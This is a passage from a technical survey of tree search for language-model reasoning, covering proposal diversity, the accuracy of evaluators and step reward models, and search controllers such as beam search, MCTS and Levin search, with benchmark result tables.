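| GSM8K | 72.4% → 82.0% | 9.6 | 87.8% → 93.2% | 5.4 |
| MATH-500 | 42.8% → 55.4% | 12.6 | 73.8% → 82.8% | 9.0 |
| Game of 24 | 61.0% → 88.0% | 27.0 | 64.5% → 88.5% | 24.0 |
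| Blocks (planning) | 41.0% → 67.0% | 26.0 | 50.5% → 69.5% | 19.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5% → 70.1% | 11.6 | 68.3% → 75.0% | 6.7 |

Both models gained on every task, so there is no fixed size below which tree search fails. The stronger Qwen3 gained less on each task, as the toy model predicts for generators that already do well. Compared with a vote over eight chains, a fairer baseline, tree search gained an average of 8.1 points for Qwen2.5 and 6.2 for Qwen3. The Game of 24 scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, because the puzzles may have been easier and the verifier was different.

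A poor generator matters less when a program can try every legal step. Song and colleagues showed this with graph coloring, in which a program gives each point of a network one of three colors so that no two linked points match. They varied how often an artificial proposer suggested a correct color first. On networks of 30 points, ordinary backtracking needed a median of 236 checks when the first suggestion was correct 10% of the time and 133.5 when it was correct 60% of the time. Bad proposals slow the search but don't rule out a solution, because the program can still try the other two colors.

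A program could also list every legal move in the Game of 24. The quality of proposed steps limits what a search can find mainly on tasks with too many possible steps to list, such as writing a proof.

### The role swap on whole answers

*Variation in Verification* (2025) is the closest repeat of the full role swap with newer models, but it scores whole answers, so it involves no tree. Zhou, Xu and colleagues used the same 15 models as both generators and evaluators. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models from 2B to 72B, including several from the Qwen3 family. Each evaluator accepted or rejected the generators' answers, and the researchers measured how much more accurate the accepted answers were than the full set of answers.

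This gain was largest for weak to medium generators. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the gap between the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma-2 shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5 on a set of 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. On the full sets of problems, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator.

Strong generators gained less partly because their mistakes were harder to detect. As an evaluator, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The weaker models often contradicted themselves, while stronger models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

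If the same is true of single steps, a larger generator makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder for the evaluator to detect. Neither the toy model nor the stand-in generators in the 2024 experiment capture this effect, because their bad steps don't become more convincing as the generator improves.

Zhou and colleagues also found that models that solved more problems were generally better evaluators, which goes against the idea that evaluators of all sizes are about equally good. The relationship was strongest on problems of medium difficulty. GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as an evaluator narrowed on very easy and very hard problems, and when the answers came from strong generators. But in those cases neither evaluator raised accuracy by more than about 10 points, so the smaller model was a good substitute only where filtering answers improved accuracy little.

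### Why proposals need to differ

A generator can have a high q and still be bad for search if its proposals are all alike. Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) found in *STATe-of-Thoughts* that raising the temperature, the usual remedy, does little. They sampled eight replies to each creative-writing prompt and counted how many were meaningfully different. A single-level tree search averaged 1.97 different replies at a temperature of 0.5 and 2.78 at a temperature of 1.

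The paper's method chooses a different approach for each branch, such as a target audience, and writes the opening words of the reply to match. This raised both the count, to 4.94 at a temperature of 1, and the quality score. Ordinary tree search reached only 3.29 when the prompt described the approaches but the opening words were not forced. The prompts had no single correct answer, so the experiment shows more variety but does not show that the method solves more problems.

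In *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2025) found that a program's success depends largely on the idea behind it. They asked GPT-4o-mini for five ideas on each of 75 programming problems, then for 25 programs per idea. The success rate for a given idea tended towards either 0% or 100%, so 25 attempts at a wrong idea are little more likely to produce a correct program than one attempt.

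Their method, PlanSearch, therefore searches over plans before writing any code:

1. The model makes about three to six short observations about the problem, such as that binary search might help.
2. A program forms every set of at most two observations, including the empty set. Six observations give 1 + 6 + 15 = 22 sets.
3. For each set, the model makes further observations, and the program combines these in the same way.
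4. The model turns each resulting set into a plan in words. It then writes a second plan after the program tells it that the first is wrong.
5. The model turns each plan into pseudocode and then into a working program.

This usually yields 300 to 400 programs per problem. Many of the observations may be wrong, but they push the model towards different ideas. The table shows coverage on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, for models from 2024.

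| Model | One program | 200 by repeated sampling | 200 by PlanSearch | Added by PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0% | 53.3% | 64.9% | 11.6 |
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 73.0% | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4% | 53.2% | 70.3% | 17.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 77.0% | 21.4 |
| o1-mini | 69.5% | 90.8% | 91.3% | 0.5 |

The first four models scored within 2.4 points of each other with one program, but PlanSearch raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by almost twice as much as GPT-4o-mini's. It barely raised the score of o1-mini, a reasoning model that already explores at length before it answers.

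Wang and colleagues found that the variety of ideas was a good predictor of the relative gain in accuracy from one program to 200. They measured variety as the share of program pairs that a language model judged to use different ideas. Part of the relationship may arise because PlanSearch often lowered the accuracy of a single program, which makes any later improvement look larger in relative terms.

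Slightly worse proposals can give a higher success rate if they are more varied. In the toy model, five proposals with q = 0.5 that contain only two different steps give a success rate of 42%, while five independent proposals with q = 0.4 give 78%.

A model that does better on a single try does not necessarily offer this variety. Wang and colleagues found that many open models trained to follow instructions easily beat their untuned versions with one attempt, but lost that lead or fell behind over many attempts. They suggest that such training favors one correct answer over a range of them.

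A program can also remove repetition after the model has made its proposals. *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar, 2026) covers tasks such as planning delivery routes, where two differently worded replies can describe the same move. Its program extracts the move from each reply, discards any that break the rules and merges duplicates, so the search doesn't explore the same branch twice. Sharon describes how the decoding program can act earlier, while the model is writing a new proposal, by penalizing tokens that would repeat phrases from previous ones.

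## How well partial solutions are judged

Good, varied proposals help a tree search only if its evaluator keeps the right ones. Classical search programs evaluate positions with a heuristic function, which *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines as an estimate of the shortest path from a position to the goal. A route planner can use straight-line distance, and because this never overstates the length of the trip, some search methods can then guarantee the shortest route. Nobody has a comparable formula for a partial solution to a mathematics problem, so language-model search usually relies on evaluators that make mistakes.

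### Kinds of evaluator

The simplest evaluator is a prompted language model, often the same model that generates the steps. Tree of Thoughts prompts it for labels or votes. The model can also be asked whether a solution is correct, with the probability of "Yes" used as the score. Alternatively, it can write out a check before giving a verdict.

A reward model is a separate model that researchers train to give scores. An outcome reward model scores a complete solution by how likely its final answer is to be right. A process reward model, or step reward model, scores each step in light of the problem and the steps before it. Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, describe the usual way to build one. Researchers collect solutions, split them into steps and label each step y = 1 (good) or y = 0 (bad). They add a small output layer to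 a language model so that it returns a score R between 0 and 1, and then adjust the weights to reduce the average of

−[y log R + (1 − y) log(1 − R)].

For a good step, this penalty is 0.11 if the model gives a score of 0.9 and 2.3 if it gives 0.1.

The labels can come from people, who marked 800,000 steps for one widely used dataset, or from a program that continues the solution from each step many times and records how often it reaches the known answer. Automatic labels are cheaper, but they measure how often one generator succeeds from that point, and a generator can reach the right answer after a faulty step.

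Programs can also check answers without a language model. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) separates checkers that never accept a wrong answer, such as proof checkers, from those that sometimes do, such as unit tests. Unit tests run a program on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so a program can pass them all and still fail on an untested input. They also can't score a half-written program that doesn't run.

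### What an accepted answer is worth

Suppose a generator is correct with probability p, and the evaluator accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. The probability that an accepted answer is correct is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose an evaluator accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If a weak generator answers correctly with probability p = 0.02, then 1,000 answers include 20 correct ones and 980 wrong ones. The evaluator accepts 18 of the correct answers and 98 of the wrong ones, so only 16% of accepted answers are correct. If a stronger generator has p = 0.3, the evaluator accepts 270 correct answers and 70 wrong ones out of 1,000, so 79% of accepted answers are correct.

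Sampling until the evaluator accepts an answer doesn't change these figures, because each new answer to the problem has the same chance of being correct, however many the evaluator has rejected. The weak generator needs about nine tries on average to get an answer accepted and the stronger one about three, but an answer accepted on the fiftieth try is no more reliable than one accepted on the first.

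The calculation is simpler in odds, the ratio of correct to wrong answers. The evaluator multiplies the odds by t/f, which is 9 here. The weak generator's odds rise from 1:49 to 9:49, so its answers are still mostly wrong. The stronger generator's odds rise from 3:7 to 27:7, which makes it fairly reliable.

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) prove that the wrong answers an evaluator accepts cap accuracy, while the correct answers it rejects only slow the search down. For the weak generator, accepting every correct answer would raise accuracy from 16% to only 17%. Accepting 1% of wrong answers instead of 10% would raise it to 65%.

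Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, used this limit to define verifier gain, the accuracy of accepted answers minus the generator's own accuracy. In the example, verifier gain is 14 points for the weak generator and 49 for the stronger one. The researchers then ran the resampling for 144 generator-evaluator pairs, and verifier gain predicted the actual gains much better with up to ten attempts than with up to three.

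A weak generator often does better than the example suggests, because evaluators catch a larger share of its mistakes than of a strong generator's, as Zhou and colleagues found. In their mathematics tests, an evaluator accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weaker model and 83% from a stronger one. Suppose it also accepts 90% of correct answers from both, and that the weaker model is right 30% of the time and the stronger one 60%. Accepted answers are then correct 55% of the time for the weaker model and 62% for the stronger one. If the evaluator accepted only 32% of the stronger model's wrong answers too, the stronger model's figure would be 81%.

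### Resampling against incomplete tests

Stroebl and colleagues studied whether a weaker model could match a stronger one at programming by writing programs until one passed the tests. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short Python tasks with few tests each, and their extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more. They used the original tests as the evaluator and the extended ones to decide whether a program was really correct. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and at least 50 on MBPP+.

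If a model resamples until a program passes the original tests, its accuracy approaches the share of passing programs that are correct. For many of the weaker models, the estimated limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single try, so no amount of resampling would have let them match it.

One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also turned each number into a whole number, so 2.5 would become 2. The program passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

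Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models produce more of these programs because they understand the tasks less well. A simpler explanation, based on the formula above, is that a lower p reduces the share of accepted programs that are correct, even if every wrong program has the same chance of passing. The limits Stroebl and colleagues report are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

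Across a whole benchmark, more attempts also raise the share of accepted programs that are wrong. On any one task, the chance that an accepted program is wrong stays the same, but easy tasks finish early and later attempts go mostly to hard ones. The researchers built a small model of this effect, using values measured for Llama-3.1-8B. The model assumes that 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. A program accepted on the first attempt is then correct 84% of the time. That falls to 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third, and it approaches 37% after many.

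If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system in this example should stop after two attempts. Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best stopping point from real samples. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared. When a wrong program does no harm, further attempts still help, because they sometimes solve a task that earlier attempts did not.

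The ceiling comes largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise it. A proof checker would remove it. The experiment casts some doubt on results that count a passed test as a success, such as the gain from 250 attempts on SWE-bench Lite. Some of those bug fixes may have passed the project's tests without being correct.

### How accurate the evaluator must be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how accurate an evaluator must be before tree search is worthwhile. They compared tree search with re-ranking, their name for best-of-N. The generator was always CodeLlama-13B, which wrote database queries for two benchmarks, Spider and Bird, and Python programs for GSM8K problems.

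The first experiment used a simulated evaluator with access to the right answers. It returned the true score s with a set probability and 1 − s otherwise. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when that probability was 80% or lower, but it improved sharply at 90% and overtook re-ranking.

They then tested real models as evaluators by showing them pairs of programs, one correct and one wrong. The table gives the share of pairs in which the correct program received the higher score. Guessing would give 50%.

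| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 54.0% | 44.6% | 48.6% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4 | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| CodeLlama-13B, shown the program's output | 83.6% | 79.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-3.5, shown the program's output | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |

On database queries, running the programs helped more than replacing the 13B model with GPT-4. In half of a sample of the 13B model's errors on Bird, it had preferred a query that didn't run, which an ordinary program can detect.

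Even with this help, tree search didn't clearly beat re-ranking. The best evaluator on Spider was a CodeLlama-13B model that the researchers trained for the task and showed each program's output. With it, re-ranking solved 70.3% of the Spider problems, while tree search solved 67.5% and was at least 10 to 20 times slower. With a perfect evaluator, tree search raised accuracy on Spider from 71.0% to 76.2%. Its leads on Bird and GSM8K were too small to rule out chance.

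The researchers also examined 61 problems that re-ranking solved and tree search did not. In 35 of them, the evaluator had scored a wrong program above a correct one. In the other 26, the search stopped before it found a correct program.

The 90% figure is a rough guide for one generator and three benchmarks. GPT-4 exceeded it on GSM8K, but the researchers didn't run the full search with GPT-4 because of the cost. The figure is for finished programs. Models were poor at judging partial ones, so in the tree search the generator completed each partial program before the evaluator scored it.

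### Why two studies disagree about the evaluator

This result seems to conflict with *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, which concluded that the generator's size matters far more than the evaluator's. But Chen, White and colleagues kept the generator fixed, so their experiment could show only the effect of the evaluator. They acknowledge that the generator could matter too and leave that question to future work.

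The later study varied both, but its 8B and 70B evaluators happened to judge the two puzzles about equally well. When it used stand-in evaluators, every generator did better as the evaluators became more accurate. Both studies found that the evaluator's accuracy matters, and the later one also found that a bigger evaluator isn't always more accurate.

Improving the generator can still help more than improving the evaluator. Raising p from 0.02 to 0.3 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 21. To get the same gain from a better evaluator, the share of wrong answers it accepts would have to fall from 10% to just under 0.5%.

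### Whether larger models judge better

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models with 0.5B to 72B parameters on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, logic and factual questions. Larger evaluators were more accurate overall and rejected fewer correct answers. The share of wrong answers they accepted changed less consistently with size and often rose. Accepting wrong answers is the error that limits how accurate search can be, so a larger evaluator can be more accurate overall without raising that limit.

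How well a model judges answers depends heavily on which model wrote them. Models that solved more problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or others in their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Models gained the least from judging their own answers, and more capable models gained no more from this than weaker ones.

Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models gain little because they already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of replies from the Qwen3 family and 73% from the DeepSeek family, compared with 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. This matters for Tree of Thoughts, where one model usually both generates and evaluates partial solutions. The experiments scored complete answers rather than partial solutions, but they suggest that a search with a modern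 generator should use an evaluator from another family.

Problem difficulty also limits how much a larger evaluator can help. Zhou and colleagues found that balanced accuracy on hard mathematics problems levelled off at about 65% as evaluators became more capable. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing gives 50%.

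Evaluators often judged an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing the results. When they rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, their own solution contained a mistake 39% of the time.

Several weak evaluators may be able to replace a strong one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reports that Weaver, a system that combines the scores of several evaluators, can let smaller models match larger ones.

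### Why step reward models accept wrong steps

Step reward models are meant to judge partial solutions, but many accept wrong steps too readily. Agrawal and colleagues compared several on PRMBench, a challenging test of individual reasoning steps. The table's last column shows t/f, the factor by which acceptance multiplies the odds that a step is correct.

| Evaluator | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Odds multiplied by |
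|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval 7B | 96% | 79% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B | 95% | 69% | 1.4 |
| ThinkPRM 7B | 83% | 49% | 1.7 |
| PRISM 7B | 87% | 47% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 83% | 42% | 2.0 |
| GenPRM 7B | 52% | 26% | 2.0 |

All these factors are far below the 9 in the earlier example. They are only a rough guide to search, because search usually ranks steps by score and doesn't need a fixed cutoff. Still, the 7B models differ widely, so training matters a lot at a given size.

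Agrawal and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training labels. In the large human-labelled dataset, 73% of steps are correct but only 14% of complete solutions are, because a failed solution usually contains many correct steps before its first error. A model that marked every step as correct would therefore be right 73% of the time.

PRISM trains the evaluator to compare two possible next steps after the same beginning. If the good step scores r₁ and the bad one r₂, the penalty is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty is large when the bad step scores higher. As extra bad examples, PRISM uses steps from later in the same solution, which may be true but come too early. Training the Qwen model this way cut the share of wrong steps it accepted from 69% to 47%, but raised the share of correct steps it rejected from 4% to 13%. It also improved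 accuracy in best-of-N and beam search.

### Unfamiliar reasoning and early steps

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested the same Qwen step reward model with a 7B Qwen generator on 23 mathematics benchmarks. At least one of eight complete solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems. A vote among the eight scored 71.4%, and picking the one with the best final score from the reward model scored 72.7%. The best tree search scored 71.9%, despite generating many more tokens.

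The evaluator's scores were least informative early in a solution, when tree search relies on them most. Their correlation with whether the final answer was correct was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since a sound first step can still lead to a wrong answer. But the correlation was also lower on benchmarks unlike GSM8K and MATH, the sources of the evaluator's training problems. Cinquin and colleagues conclude that best-of-N is less affected because it scores only complete solutions.

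Unfamiliar writing can cause the same trouble as unfamiliar problems. Song, Ma and colleagues paired two step reward models with two 7B generators from different families, using 50 questions from MATH-500. To measure a reward model's uncertainty, they scored the same step several times, randomly switching off parts of the network each time. The scores varied much more when the generator's reasoning was unlike the reward model's training data, and search accuracy dropped. In one case, a step with a calculation error scored 0.85 and a correct step scored 0.76. The wrong step's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.18, compared with 0.03 for the correct one, so the search program could have used the spread to identify the higher score as less trustworthy.

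Song, Ma and colleagues prove that the expected loss from these errors grows in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose each step has a 20% chance of including an unfamiliar candidate, the evaluator then picks the wrong step a quarter of the time, and each wrong pick lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points. Over 20 steps, the expected loss would be at least 20 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.1, or 10 percentage points. To reduce it, they score promising but uncertain steps again before dropping them. On their hardware, one extra scoring pass took about an eighteenth as long as generating a step, and the method beat ordinary beam search and best-of-N on MATH-500 with the same total compute.

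Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, adjust the scores of partial solutions to match how often those solutions actually succeed, and add a margin of error. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, prove that noise makes dead ends more likely to receive misleadingly high scores as solutions get longer. Their search rule allows for plausible errors in each score and relies less on unusually high scores. It beat the methods they compared it with in 14 of 16 settings and did not require retraining the evaluator.

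## How the budget is spread over the tree

The controller determines how deep the search goes, whether it can undo a mistake, and how many candidates the evaluator chooses between. With the same generator and evaluator, results can keep improving under one controller at a budget where they have stalled or started to get worse under another.

### Beam search

Beam search, the breadth-first method from the original Tree of Thoughts, keeps the best few partial solutions at each level and never returns to the ones it drops. The number it keeps is called the width. With a width of 4 and four continuations of each partial solution, a 20-step solution requires generating and scoring about 320 steps.

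The best width depends on the budget and the problem. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) compared a fixed width of 4 with a width of √N, where N is the number of generations allowed. Both keep 4 states at 16 generations, but at 256 the √N rule keeps 16. At small budgets, choosing the best search method for each level of difficulty nearly beat best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute.

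Early pruning can discard the right answer when the right continuation is rare. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, studied beam search that ranks continuations by how often the model produces them. They constructed a case in which the right next token has probability 1/C and the search loses the right answer at least half the time if it draws C²/16 samples or fewer per step. For a token with a 2% chance, C is 50 and the threshold is 156 samples. That many samples would contain the token about three times on average, but unlikely wrong tokens sometimes turn up often enough by luck to push it out.

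Discarding tokens that appear in too small a share of samples makes the number of samples needed grow roughly in proportion to C instead of C². This works only if the model ranks the right path above every alternative at each stage. Otherwise, in some cases, extra samples don't help at all.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can return to earlier states. The program stores the whole tree and keeps two numbers for each state: how many times the search has visited it, n, and the average score v found there and below. It then repeats four steps:

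1. **Select.** Starting from the problem, the program moves down the tree, each time to the child with the highest value of v + c√(ln N/(n + 1)), where N is the number of visits to the parent.
2. **Expand.** The generator writes one or more continuations of the state it reaches.
3. **Evaluate.** The evaluator scores the new states.
4. **Back up.** The program updates the visit counts and averages of all the states on the path back to the start.

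The first term in the formula favors branches that have scored well, and the second favors branches the search has rarely tried. Suppose c is 0.5 and a state has had ten visits. Child A averages 0.6 over nine visits, and child B scored 0.5 on its only visit. A's total is 0.84 and B's is 1.04, so the program tries B. If the new step below B scores 0.2, B's average falls to 0.35 and its total to 0.80, and the program goes back to A.

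AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, made this kind of search famous. Its selection rule, PUCT, also multiplies the second term by the probability the model assigns to the step, so the search tries likely steps sooner.

A search that returns to earlier states may spend most of its budget near the top of the tree and then have to finish its best partial solution in one unsupervised pass. With four continuations per state, the first three levels can hold 84 states and the fourth another 256. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* proposes a cap on the number of states at each level. Once a level is full, the program can extend only states at that level or deeper. The table shows Qwen3-14B's average accuracy on four benchmarks and the number of tokens the generator wrote per problem.

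| Controller | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 39.5% (10K) | 41.3% (21K) | 40.7% (48K) |
| MCTS | 38.7% (33K) | 41.0% (65K) | 41.2% (115K) |
| Width-limited search | 38.3% (6K) | 42.5% (13K) | 45.7% (30K) |

Beam search and MCTS both leveled off at about 41%, while the width-limited search passed 45% with fewer tokens. Little of this lead came from the width limit. With its two optional features switched off, the method scored 41.7% on 21K tokens, only 0.4 points above beam search with the same number of tokens. Most of the remaining gain came from a rule that deletes the branches related to each finished solution, which forces the search to try a different beginning.

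### Levin tree search

Beam search and MCTS usually need an evaluator to score each new step. Levin tree search uses the probabilities that the generator has already computed, so it needs no scoring calls. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* adapts it to language models. The program always extends the state with the lowest cost,

cost(s) = g(s)/π(s),

where g(s) is the number of steps taken to reach state s and π(s) is the probability that the generator would write exactly those steps.

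Suppose the model gives first step A a probability of 0.51 and first step B 0.49. After A, it splits the probability evenly between two continuations. After B, it gives nearly all the probability to one continuation at each of the next two steps. The program extends A first because A has the lower ratio of depth to probability, 1/0.51 = 1.96 compared with 1/0.49 = 2.04 for B. A's continuations each have a ratio of 2/0.255 = 7.84, while the next two states after B have ratios of about 4.08 and 6.12, so the program then switches to B and follows it for two more steps. A depth-first search would explore everything below A before trying B.

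The rule also limits how many states the program extends before it reaches a complete answer, right or wrong. That number is at most the lowest cost of any complete answer in the sampled tree. If the tree contains a four-step answer with probability 0.1, for example, the program reaches a complete answer within 40 extensions. The limit is loose when steps are long, since 20 tokens with a probability of 90% each have a joint probability of only 12%.

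The experiments tested four small models on Blocksworld (planning how to rearrange stacked blocks), PrOntoQA (logical proofs) and sorting five numbers by swaps. The budget was the number of generated steps, with a step counted twice if it needed a separate scoring call. Each budget was large enough for depth-first search to reach a complete answer on every problem.

| Model | Blocksworld, 4 steps: depth-first → Levin | PrOntoQA: depth-first → Levin | Sorting: depth-first → Levin |
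|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.4% → 2.4% | 15.6% → 18.6% | 2% → 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.5% → 14.3% | 18.8% → 27.8% | 15% → 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.0% → 28.6% | 49.0% → 70.4% | 47% → 47% |
| Qwen2 7B | 10.7% → 11.9% | 12.8% → 21.6% | 22% → 26% |

Levin search matched or beat depth-first search in every case. Among the Llama models, its lead grew with model size on Blocksworld and PrOntoQA but not on sorting, probably because a better model's probabilities are a better guide to the right path. A larger model isn't always better, since Qwen2 7B scored below the 3B Llama model on two of the three tasks.

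### Picking the highest of many noisy scores

Any controller that keeps the top-scoring candidates tends to pick ones whose scores are too high. Suppose 16 steps are equally good, and each score is the step's true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The highest score will be about 1.8σ too high on average. With 100 steps it will be 2.5σ too high, and with 1,000 steps 3.2σ. When the number of steps n is large, the error grows roughly as σ√(2 ln n).

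Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, used this to estimate how wide a beam search should be. They assumed that one candidate is correct and that its true quality is higher than that of the n − 1 wrong ones by Δ. The best wrong candidate's inflated score catches up with the correct one's when Δ is about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). Solving for n gives the largest useful pool:

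n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

The limit is between 2 and 3 candidates if Δ equals σ, about 8 if Δ is 2σ, and about 91 if Δ is 3σ, so a modest improvement in the evaluator allows a much larger search.

The researchers tested three models on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. At width k, the program generated k continuations of each of k partial solutions, so it chose from up to k² candidates at each step. One set of runs scored candidates by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the model, and favored the most predictable. The other set scored them with a 7B step reward model trained on mathematics.

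| Model and score | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| Mistral-7B, perplexity | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B, reward model | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% |

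With perplexity as the score, accuracy began to fall at width 2 for Llama and Mistral and stayed flat for Qwen. With the reward model, all three models did best at width 4, the widest tested. The size of the declines is uncertain because the standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. The contrast between the two kinds of score is clearer, since the reward model raised accuracy for every model.

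Many of the choices based on perplexity were close to arbitrary. In Mistral's biology runs, the top two candidates' scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of 2,770 selections. In one case, the program dropped a correct path that scored −3.050 for a wrong one that scored −3.041.

Random noise alone doesn't fully explain why accuracy fell. The formula assumes that a pool of any size contains one correct candidate, so widening the search adds only wrong ones, but in practice new candidates can be correct too. If correct candidates score higher on average and the noise is the same for all, a larger pool makes the winner more likely to be correct, even though its score is more inflated. For search to do worse than a single sample, the score must consistently favor some wrong steps, or vary more for wrong steps than for right ones. Perplexity may favor some wrong steps, because a wrong step can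 be very predictable.

### When AlphaZero-style search declines

In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) found a decline caused by the selection rule. They trained Llama2-7B, a 2023 model, on worked solutions to GSM8K and the Game of 24. They then trained a second network, built on the same model, to estimate how likely a partial solution was to succeed. They used both models to compare ordinary AlphaZero-style search with their own version, ReSCALE, at three budgets. The figures are averages over several settings of tree width, depth and number of simulations (rounds of the four-step cycle).

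| Budget | GSM8K, AlphaZero-style | GSM8K, ReSCALE | Game of 24, AlphaZero-style | Game of 24, ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

On GSM8K, the medium budget was 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and the large one was 16,000 to 18,000. At the large budget, AlphaZero-style search did no better than best-of-32, which scored 53.4% with 3,500 tokens.

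The researchers examined the program's failures and found that the search had visited a few steps far more often than the rest. A step with a high early score gets more visits, and the program tends to choose the most visited step. A larger budget made the imbalance worse.

ReSCALE changes how the program chooses the next step of the solution. It first adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each candidate step's probability, then keeps the candidates with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing different steps at random according to their probabilities, so the program sometimes keeps unlikely steps.

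It then uses Sequential Halving to divide the simulations evenly among the remaining candidates and drop the worse half after each round. With eight candidates and 24 simulations, there are three rounds of eight:

- In round one, each of the eight candidates gets one simulation, and four survive.
- In round two, each of the four gets two simulations, and two survive.
- In round three, each of the two gets four simulations, and one wins.

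The winner has had seven simulations, and every candidate has had at least one. The ranking combines each candidate's original total with its estimated value. After round one, a lead of 0.1 in value outweighs a 160-fold difference in probability.

In a separate test on GSM8K with 50 simulations, ReSCALE scored 60.1%. Replacing Sequential Halving with the AlphaZero rule lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7, so Sequential Halving mattered more. On GSM8K, ReSCALE gained only 0.5 points between the medium and large budgets, less than the variation between settings. This is weak evidence for Ugadiarov and colleagues' claim that ReSCALE restores steady improvement with budget. The evidence that it avoided the decline is stronger.

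### Planning for a fixed budget

Most controllers behave the same way whether they have just started or are about to run out of tokens. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki, 2026) makes MCTS depend on ρ, the share of the budget that remains. It multiplies the exploration term by ρ, so after the search has used 8,000 of 10,000 tokens, exploration counts for a fifth as much as at the start. As the budget runs down, the search also becomes less likely to open new branches and gives a larger bonus to deeper states. It therefore starts broadly and concentrates on finishing a few solutions near the end.

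It was run on the hardest problems in MATH-500, with the same 7B reward model for every generator. The budgets count only the generator's output.

| Model and method | 10K tokens | 20K tokens | 30K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, repeated sampling | 63.2% | 66.4% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MCTS | 61.9% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, budget-aware MCTS | 66.2% | 69.9% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, repeated sampling | 76.6% | 76.1% | 76.6% |
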